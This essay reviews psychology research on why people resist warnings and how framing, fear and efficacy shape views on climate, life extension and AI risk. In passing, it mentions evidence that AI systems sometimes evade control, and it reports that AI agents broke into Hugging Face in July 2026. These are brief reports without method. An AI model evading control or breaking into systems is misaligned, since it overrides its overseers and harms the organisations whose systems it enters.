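Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, found that people's belief in a problem can depend on the remedy they hear about. Participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then read about a policy to address the rise. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through green technology, 55% did. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' belief, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014).

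Liberals responded similarly on crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, so the true gap could be much narrower than 33 points. Distrust of the author may also explain part of the gap. A carbon tax suggests that the author is on the left, and a Republican who already distrusts left-wing authors has some reason to discount their facts.

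Larger tests of climate messages give little support to the idea that liberals and conservatives need different ones. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. None increased donations. According to a summary of the study, a system-preservation message increased people's intentions to act politically the most, by 3.7 points. So appeals to the American way of life may work a little, though perhaps not because they calm conservatives in particular. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives by appealing to conservative values.

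### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that one voter's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but can do the voter great harm if it offends friends, family and colleagues. People may therefore benefit from believing what their group believes, even if everyone is worse off when whole groups ignore the evidence. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

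In his best-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans made-up results like these from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream did harm, since only 75% of those who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. This is easy to miss because the biggest number, 223, is the number of users who improved. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For them, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most. Kahan concluded that people use their reasoning ability to defend their side.

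That conclusion has not held up well. After several failed replications, Kahan's side replied that the samples were too small or unrepresentative, and a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) disputed one of the failures in detail. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) then used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, and five political topics. More numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer suited their politics, but people of all abilities were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when it did. So identity biases reasoning, but greater numerical ability does not seem to make the bias worse.

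Identity may matter more than money in defensive hostility. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether 4,000 American adults would distort their beliefs about climate change to justify keeping money they could have donated to fight it, and found no good evidence that they did.

### The geoengineering experiment

If a remedy can threaten someone's identity, a different remedy might make the same science easier to accept. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this on 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Their working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, describes the design.

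The researchers first measured participants' values. At one end were hierarchical individualists, who tend to respect authority and prize commerce. At the other were egalitarian communitarians, who tend to distrust commerce as a source of inequality. Each participant then read one of three news stories:

- Scientists call for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. The pictures showed smokestacks and women under a "Save the climate" banner.
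- Scientists call for investment in geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the environment such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.
- A town makes property developers put up money for traffic lights. This was the control.

Everyone then read the same climate science article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so even the planned limits would not prevent disasters. Participants judged whether the study was convincing, its computer models were reliable and its authors were biased.

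The news story made no meaningful difference to the average verdict, but in both countries the two groups disagreed more after the story about carbon limits than after the one about geoengineering. Hierarchical individualists who had read about geoengineering rated the study about 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had read about carbon limits. Among egalitarian communitarians, those who had read about geoengineering rated it 0.20 lower.

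So about half of the narrowing happened because the people most inclined to accept climate science became less convinced by it. Kahan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted both groups to rely less on identity when judging the evidence. Someone who wants more people to accept sound science could reasonably be disappointed.

The groups were also no closer after reading about geoengineering than after reading about traffic lights. The safest reading is that the story about limits pushed people apart, at least in America, and the geoengineering story did not. Kahan and colleagues answer that real life has no control condition, because people usually hear about climate science together with some proposal. But the geoengineering story also did not significantly change the gap between the groups in concern about climate change itself. Average concern was slightly higher after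 that story than in the control group, which counts against the fear that a technical fix makes people complacent.

The paper's abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to cutting emissions, but the scientists in the geoengineering story called it a more effective alternative to even stricter limits. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that this misrepresented what scientists think. Anyone who copied the method would need a remedy that suits the audience and that experts recommend.

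### Hostility toward people who warn about AI

All four mechanisms could make people hostile to warnings about AI. A call for a ban threatens freedom, and a claim that leading companies are gambling with everyone's lives threatens faith in the system that rewards those companies. People who dislike regulation have a reason to doubt a danger that seems to require it, and the president's supporters may feel disloyal if they take seriously something he has called a hoax.

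Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) shows how hard it is to tell defensiveness from disagreement. Andreessen attacks the people worried about AI risk by comparing their movement to an apocalyptic cult. He also addresses their claim, arguing that AI is code that people own and control, without the drives that evolution gave to animals, and so will not decide to kill anyone. That argument deserves an answer, and MIRI has one, since its argument about aims and power doesn't assume animal drives. Andreessen's firm profits from AI, but he may also sincerely believe that markets save lives, and he would probably have written the same essay for either reason.

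Solution aversion would be easier to test. Researchers could show people the same evidence that AI systems sometimes evade control, but present some with an international halt as the remedy and others with a large programme of defensive technology. If people who favour free markets found the evidence more convincing with the second remedy, part of their doubt would come from their dislike of a halt. Egalitarians might react in the opposite way, as they did in the geoengineering experiment.

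### Hostility toward AI, its makers and its users

For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. A minority opposed each use, ranging from 6% to 44%, but most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. People who opposed one use also tended to oppose the others, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI. In their analysis of 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, described in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI was more moralised than vaccines or genetically modified organisms, and its moralisation rose most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

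This could be defensive, but the survey can't show that it is. Someone who thinks a romantic chatbot degrades love has a principled objection, like someone who thinks machines should never decide to kill. Inzlicht prefers moral judgements that respond to consequences, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether they should. Other respondents may not have believed the hypothetical. A person who distrusts AI companies may hear "suppose it proved safe" as "suppose the companies told you it was safe".

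People also distinguish sharply between uses. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked nearly 600 Americans about 100 applications, from controlling spacecraft to monitoring employees. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and loss of accountability together explained more than 90% of the differences between applications in how acceptable people found them. This suggests that a less risky or more honest product would meet less hostility, although a general feeling about AI could still raise or lower the acceptability of every application without changing how they compare.

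Supporters of AI moralise too. Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals and found that those who raised moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, and rarely both. One interviewee thought the most ethical thing people could do was perpetuate "fully sapient and sentient intelligence". Andreessen has said that preventing AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder.

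People who use AI also meet some hostility. In four experiments published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people judged colleagues who used AI at work to be lazier and less competent than those who got help from other sources. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task, so evidence can reduce this prejudice at least somewhat.

#### Data centres

Local opposition had blocked or delayed American data centres worth $64 billion by March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large complex called Project Blue after residents packed public meetings to complain about water, electricity and secrecy.

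Much of this anger looks justified or at least reasoned. PJM runs the electricity grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, and its independent monitor calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. Identity-protective cognition is also a poor explanation for the protests, because they cross party lines. Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

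Reactance, the urge to resist a perceived loss of freedom, may play some part. People who learn that officials signed confidentiality agreements before telling the town about a project have lost a say they thought they had. But that loss is real, and a developer who calls them irrational should still tell them how much water and power the project would use.

A few people have gone much further than protest. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Days later, police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Attacks like these target people directly, and they can damage deliberation even when nobody is hurt, because a councillor who fears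 for their family may vote differently or resign. They are very weak evidence about the motives of the residents who came to the meetings in Tucson, or about whether a town should approve a data centre.

### Life extension and the "pro-aging trance"

Supporters of life extension have long suspected their opponents of defensiveness. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wants to treat ageing by repairing the damage that builds up in the body. In *Ending Aging* (2007), written with Michael Rae, de Grey describes a "pro-aging trance". He argues that people who face a horrible fate they can't escape are better off if they stop thinking about it, or convince themselves that it is for the best. He thinks this was sensible while nothing could be done about ageing, but that once treatment becomes possible, the same habit leads people to oppose research that might save them.

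Nick Bostrom turned a similar idea into a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. Nobody can hurt it, so the kingdom builds railways to deliver the victims efficiently, and wise men say that being eaten gives life meaning. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects that a finite life is a blessing. The missile kills the dragon, and the king grieves for everyone who died because the kingdom started so late.

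The fable illustrates well how people might come to praise something only because they can't change it, but it isn't evidence that they have. The dragon does nothing useful and killing it harms nobody, so the story presupposes an answer to the main ethical question, which is whether much longer lives would have serious drawbacks.

Survey evidence for the pro-aging trance is mixed. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120. Of these, 56% said they would not want the treatments, but 68% thought that most other people would. About two-thirds thought longer lives would strain natural resources, and a similar share thought only the wealthy would have access to the treatments. These are ordinary worries about consequences, though people may also use them to justify a feeling they already have.

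Many people also seem to imagine that a longer life would mean extra decades of frailty. In 2016, Yael Donner and colleagues, some of whom worked in longevity research, surveyed 1,000 Americans. About three-quarters wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they were guaranteed good health, compared with 57% without the guarantee. We would expect this difference if people were weighing a treatment by what it would do for them. If they were in a real trance, the guarantee should have changed fewer minds.

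Some objections to life extension are clearly not defensive. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become meaningless, because a person with a settled character would run out of things worth wanting. His argument is about living forever, so someone can accept it and still want to live to 150.

The objection that longer lives would cause overpopulation is strong if people keep having children at the same rate, and weak if they have far fewer. In a stable population, the number of people alive equals the number of births a year multiplied by the average lifespan. With 130 million births a year and a lifespan of 75 years, that makes 9.75 billion people. If lifespan doubled and births stayed the same, the population would grow to 19.5 billion, but if births also halved, it would stay at 9.75 billion.

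Another worry about life extension is that the old would never make room for the young. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) found that after eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had not worked with them published more in the deceased scientists' fields. If nobody retired or died, new ideas might spread more slowly. Supporters of life extension can answer that fixed terms of office and new research funds would produce turnover more kindly than death does, but they have to make that argument, because calling the worry a trance doesn't address it.

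### When the diagnosis replaces the argument

C. S. Lewis called this mistake Bulverism, which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented in 1941, who at the age of five heard his mother tell his father, "You say that because you are a man," and concluded that he need never refute anyone again. De Grey makes this mistake if he uses the trance to dismiss Williams. People who fear AI make it when they attribute every doubt to denial, as do AI companies when they dismiss all protest as fear of change.

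This objection is right as a criticism of how people argue. A defensive person can still be correct, so a psychological explanation of a claim is useful only after someone has shown that the claim is wrong. These explanations also apply to the people who offer them, since researchers who have spent ten years on AI safety have an identity to protect, as do those who have spent ten years building AI.

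The objection is weaker against the experiments. Campbell and Kay showed everyone the same temperature forecast and varied only the remedy, so they could tell that the remedy had changed beliefs at the group level. But they couldn't tell whether a particular Republican would have believed the forecast if he had read about green technology instead. This is even harder to know in a public argument, where nobody controls what people hear. Campaigners can reasonably use this research to decide which remedies to mention alongside a warning, but not to determine whether a particular critic is wrong.

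After insults from both sides, de Grey's own plan eventually got a better hearing. In 2005 Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, called de Grey a troll in an editorial that mentioned his beard, his clothes and his beer drinking. Later that year the magazine and de Grey's foundation offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that the plan was so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate. In 2006 the judges decided that no entry had done so, but they also thought de Grey was a long way from proving that the plan would work.

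## What framing and fear do in experiments

The judges of de Grey's prize had time to study his plan, but most people meet a disputed idea in a headline or a short post, so campaigners worry a lot about wording. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, and several teams have tested messages about AI since 2024, though these tests measure different things. A message can make people more concerned without getting them to act, and it can get them to sign a petition without helping them understand it.

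### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in different words. The standard example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans if nobody stopped it. One group chose between these programmes:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

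Most of them (72%) chose A. Another group read about deaths instead:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

This time 78% chose the gamble, programme D, although C has the same outcome as A and D has the same odds as B. All four programmes save 200 people on average.

Tversky and Kahneman explained these choices by proposing that each extra life counts for a little less than the one before, whether people are counting the saved or the dead. In 1992 they estimated, from choices about money, that a gain of x feels worth about x^0.88. If the same formula holds for lives, saving 200 people for certain feels worth about 106, while a one-third chance of saving all 600 feels worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so people prefer the certain option. When they count deaths, 400 certain deaths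 feel like a loss of about 195, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of two-thirds of 600^0.88, or about 186, so they prefer the gamble.

In a project published in 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the same effect, at about half its original size. Some of it may come from how people understand the sentences. The psychologist David Mandel found that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case A really is better than C.

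Emphasis framing means stressing some facts or values over others. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman cite an experiment that asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When the question began "Given the importance of free speech", 85% said yes. When it began "Given the risk of violence", 45% did. Free speech and violence are both relevant to the question, so these people weren't necessarily being irrational.

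A 10% chance that AI kills everyone is also a 90% chance that it doesn't, and choosing between those descriptions is equivalence framing. But most arguments about AI messages are about emphasis, such as whether to talk about jobs, children or extinction. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question presented it. Framing may not explain the whole gap, because the version with the least support was about national-security testing of the most capable models, and people could reasonably prefer one kind of oversight to another.

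### Why the effects shrink

In a typical framing experiment, people read one message and answer questions a few minutes later. In politics, people hear from both sides and may not vote or write to anyone for months.

In experiments Chong and Druckman published in 2007, people who read two equally strong opposing frames ended up with roughly the opinions they would have had without either. A strong frame swayed opinion more than a weak one, even when people read the weak one more often. In a 2010 paper, they spread the messages over days or weeks. Most people then gave too much weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

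In a made-up example, suppose a frame moves opinion by 8 points and loses half of its remaining effect every week. Opponents of an AI law publish their message, and three weeks later its supporters publish an equally strong one. A week after that, the opponents' message still moves opinion by half a point and the supporters' message by 4 points. The supporters are 3.5 points ahead only because they published last.

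Effects fade similarly in real campaigns. In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise when and where about $2 million of its broadcast advertising ran. The television advertisements had a large effect on whom people planned to vote for, but most of that effect disappeared within about a week.

Chong and Druckman found that people who evaluated the messages carefully as they received them resisted this effect. Their opinions were steadier, and they gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. This is one reason to care about deliberation as well as wording.

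### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the catastrophe narrative think it draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects other examples. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, sees the extinction narrative as a diversion created by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts the intelligence explosion, adds that companies use it to look concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure on them to fix present problems.

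Ordinary people might stop worrying about biased software once they hear about the risk of extinction from AI. Institutions might also neglect it, because their time and money are limited.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about ordinary people in three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the May experiment. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

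Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
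|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An effect of 0.28 would result if 28 people in 100 moved up by one point and nobody else moved. The existential headlines made existential harm seem more plausible and, if anything, did the same for immediate harm. The −0.42 effect is the only real sign of distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found no such effect.

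Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as greater worry about present problems. That slightly overstates the finding, since someone can think extinction is much less likely than biased hiring and still worry more about extinction.

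A participant filling in a rating scale can give bias an 8 and extinction a 6 without choosing between them, but a committee with time for only ten hearings has to choose its topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but says it leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the "normal technology" essay, has said he was wrong about distraction for both individuals and institutions. His evidence on institutions is that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, for example in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they seldom want to work together.

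One example can't settle the institutional version of the argument, but a researcher could test it by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases about biased or unsafe AI products before and after each surge of talk about extinction. If the argument is right, these counts should fall after a surge, or at least grow more slowly than they otherwise would have.

### Style and substance

Another common complaint is that if journalists write that a model "thinks" or "decides", readers will come to believe it has a mind and will either trust it or fear it too much.

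Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems (programs that suggest films or products) and edited each into two versions. In one version, for example, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Americans recruited through Prolific answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages and answered again. The researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

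They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as under the rival hypothesis. With the data for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, replacement of workers and AI's overall impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

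So a campaigner who replaces every "thinks" with "computes" probably won't change many minds in the short term. Years of reading about machines that think might still have an effect, but this experiment couldn't detect it.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply (Bayes factor about 147,000), and they became less confident that testing could make AI safe. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, a central fear in the catastrophe narrative. The before and after surveys used different questions on that topic, which may have hidden a change.

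A spoken argument can also change people's views, at least in the short term. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and Kestin then presented him with counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

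The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped to write the paper. People may also have given higher estimates out of politeness to a speaker they had just heard for an hour. A higher estimate also doesn't show that they understood the argument better. To measure understanding, Kestin and Soares would have had to ask people to explain the argument, or the best objection to it.

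Facts about AI may change people's opinions of it more than using it does. In an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to what they thought about AI in government decisions, but factual information could shift their views significantly.

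### From concern to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want laws against catastrophic AI should mostly talk about issues other than catastrophe. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

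The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 screens with four messages on each, and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. Each message appeared about three times per person. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Jobs ranked first, the messages about children consistently did well, and existential risk ranked last.

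Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

This method can only rank messages against each other. Even if all 18 would move people to act, one would still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. Most importantly, the researchers asked which messages would make people act but didn't check whether anyone did. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

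The researchers have a stake in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Another works for the campaign agency Blue State, and another for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They openly want a public movement, but they also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to do worse than the others.

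A larger British trial had a similar result for extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

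The index compares the harms with each other, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted. Jobs did much worse than in the American test, which is a reason not to treat either ranking as a fact about human nature. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That fits research on climate change, where anger often accompanies activism, but people who are already inclined to act may also get angry more easily. Social Change Lab said in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to produce evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

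Both tests took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and extinction may have done badly partly because it sounded made up. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in late July and again in August, using dials to record people's reactions as they listened. The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, the consultants replaced the famous names with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says this had "a sizable persuasive effect", and that many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the break-in, were horrified.

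I would give this some weight but not much. The report gives no sample sizes, and the consultants also changed other parts of the script. For instance, they openly compared the danger with science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people stupider with the claim that it is dehumanising. Still, unlike a list of worried executives, a real incident gives a sceptic something to check.

The July groups also supported six specific policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives favored particular measures, such as an off switch, more than they favored "more regulation". So people may support a law that would help prevent a catastrophe even if they don't accept the most frightening forecast.

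Telling people that a danger is near doesn't reliably make them more worried about it. In March 2024 Anil Menon and a colleague told Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those who read the early dates were not significantly more alarmed. Personalised stories may work better, since *The As-If Machine* (2026) found that they made distant risks feel closer.

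Even a large change in attitudes may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to change people's opinions, or persuade them to sign real petitions or give to charity. Across 17,950 responses, the chatbots often succeeded at both. But they found no sign that persuasion that worked well on attitudes also worked well on behaviour. If the same holds for campaign messages, we can infer very little about petition signing from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, or about signers' beliefs from Social Change Lab's petition.

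### Fear appeals

A fear appeal tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have long suspected that too much fear is self-defeating. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students lectures on dental hygiene and found that the mildest lecture improved their brushing more than the one with the most gruesome pictures.

The communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation in 1992, the extended parallel process model. It describes what happens when someone meets a frightening message:

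1. They judge the threat. How bad would it be, and could it happen to me? If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they get frightened and judge their efficacy. Does anything work against this, and could I do it?
3. If they think so, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they don't, they try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry at whoever brought it up.

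Witte and colleagues later turned this model into a questionnaire. They put a person's efficacy and threat scores on a common scale and subtract threat from efficacy. The model predicts action if the result is positive and avoidance if it is negative. More fear can therefore help or hurt. Someone with an efficacy score of 6 should act on a threat score of 4, but might turn away from a threat score of 8.

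A 1965 experiment shows what efficacy can add. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. Some students also got a map showing the health centre and were asked to look over their week and choose a time to go. Nearly 30% of the students who read about the danger and got this plan had the injection, compared with about 3% of those who only read about the danger, though the groups were small. Fear mattered too, because students who got the plan without the booklet's warning did not get vaccinated. The map told the students almost nothing new, since they already knew where the health centre was.

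#### Does fear backfire without efficacy?

The largest review of research on fear appeals is a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person exposed to a fear appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

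Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2013. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found just six. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018 Kok and colleagues argued that people who rely on the more optimistic reviews misread the evidence, partly because those reviews mix behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change.

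Both sides' evidence supports including an effective response in a frightening message. They disagree about what happens without one. Six studies are too few to show that fear then does harm, so I think Tannenbaum and colleagues have the stronger argument on that narrow point, at least for health.

It's less clear that their result carries over to AI. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows that quitting would help, even if the packet doesn't mention it, so a health message without an efficacy statement often reaches people who already have some sense of efficacy. Someone who reads that superintelligence may kill everyone might have no idea what to do. Smokers can also protect themselves by quitting, whatever other people do, while a person worried about AI needs a law or a treaty. They have to believe that the policy would work, that their own contribution would matter, and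 that enough other people would join in.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different reason why extinction messages fail. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world, but they admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. The theory is also in some doubt, because a study across many laboratories, published in 2022, failed to reproduce one of its classic findings. Low efficacy is a simpler explanation of why extinction did badly in their test, since people know how to object to a data centre but find it much harder to picture how to stop superintelligence.

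### Large numbers and hope

People also find it hard to feel much about the prospect of extinction. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for the way survivors of Hiroshima stopped feeling anything amid so much death. The psychologist Paul Slovic applied it to people who read about distant disasters and feel little more for thousands of victims than for a few.

In a 1997 study, Slovic and colleagues asked people about sending clean water to refugee camps. The water would save 4,500 lives either way, but people were more willing to send it to a camp of 11,000 than to one of 250,000, where the number saved seemed small by comparison. Ten years later, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics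 about millions of people gave $1.14.

Charities acted on this finding, but later studies have cast doubt on the Rokia result. A 2023 replication with about 1,000 people found no difference between the girl's story and the statistics, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that the average effect of a single identified victim was close to zero. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a more encouraging test, in which the most compelling AI story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports, so campaigners who copied it would have to label it as fiction.

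Even people who want to prevent extinction may not see why it would be much worse than other disasters. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was bigger than the difference between the first and second. That share rose to about three-quarters when people were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future.

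Evidence on climate change suggests that campaigners who want to replace fear with hope should be careful about which kind of hope they encourage. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans who were hopeful because people were starting to act were more willing to support climate policy and take political action, while those who hoped that God or nature would take care of the problem were less willing. In a 2016 experiment by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, good news about carbon emissions made people feel less at risk and less motivated to act. An AI campaigner who announces that companies are finally taking safety seriously might well have the same effect.

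The choice between fear and hope also depends on a campaign's goal. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported testing 11 ways to communicate about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A deliberately gloomy message increased online sharing of climate information the most, by about 12 percentage points. Support for climate policy rose most when participants wrote a letter to a future child, but by under 3 points. None of the 11 increased how much tedious work people would do to have trees planted, and several, including the gloomy message, reduced it.

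### A warning that gave people nothing to do

This research bears on Forlini's complaint about Jacob Coxon's viral warning of September 2026. Forlini wrote that a friend had asked her what to do about the AI apocalypse, and that Coxon's post offered no answer. It didn't name a project to shut down, a law to pass or an executive who should resign, so she thought it was more likely to create anxiety than change.

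Forlini's demand for evidence is a separate complaint. In Witte's model, proof would make the threat more believable, while a law or a phone number would raise efficacy. A post with plenty of proof but no suggested action could frighten people even more without helping them act.

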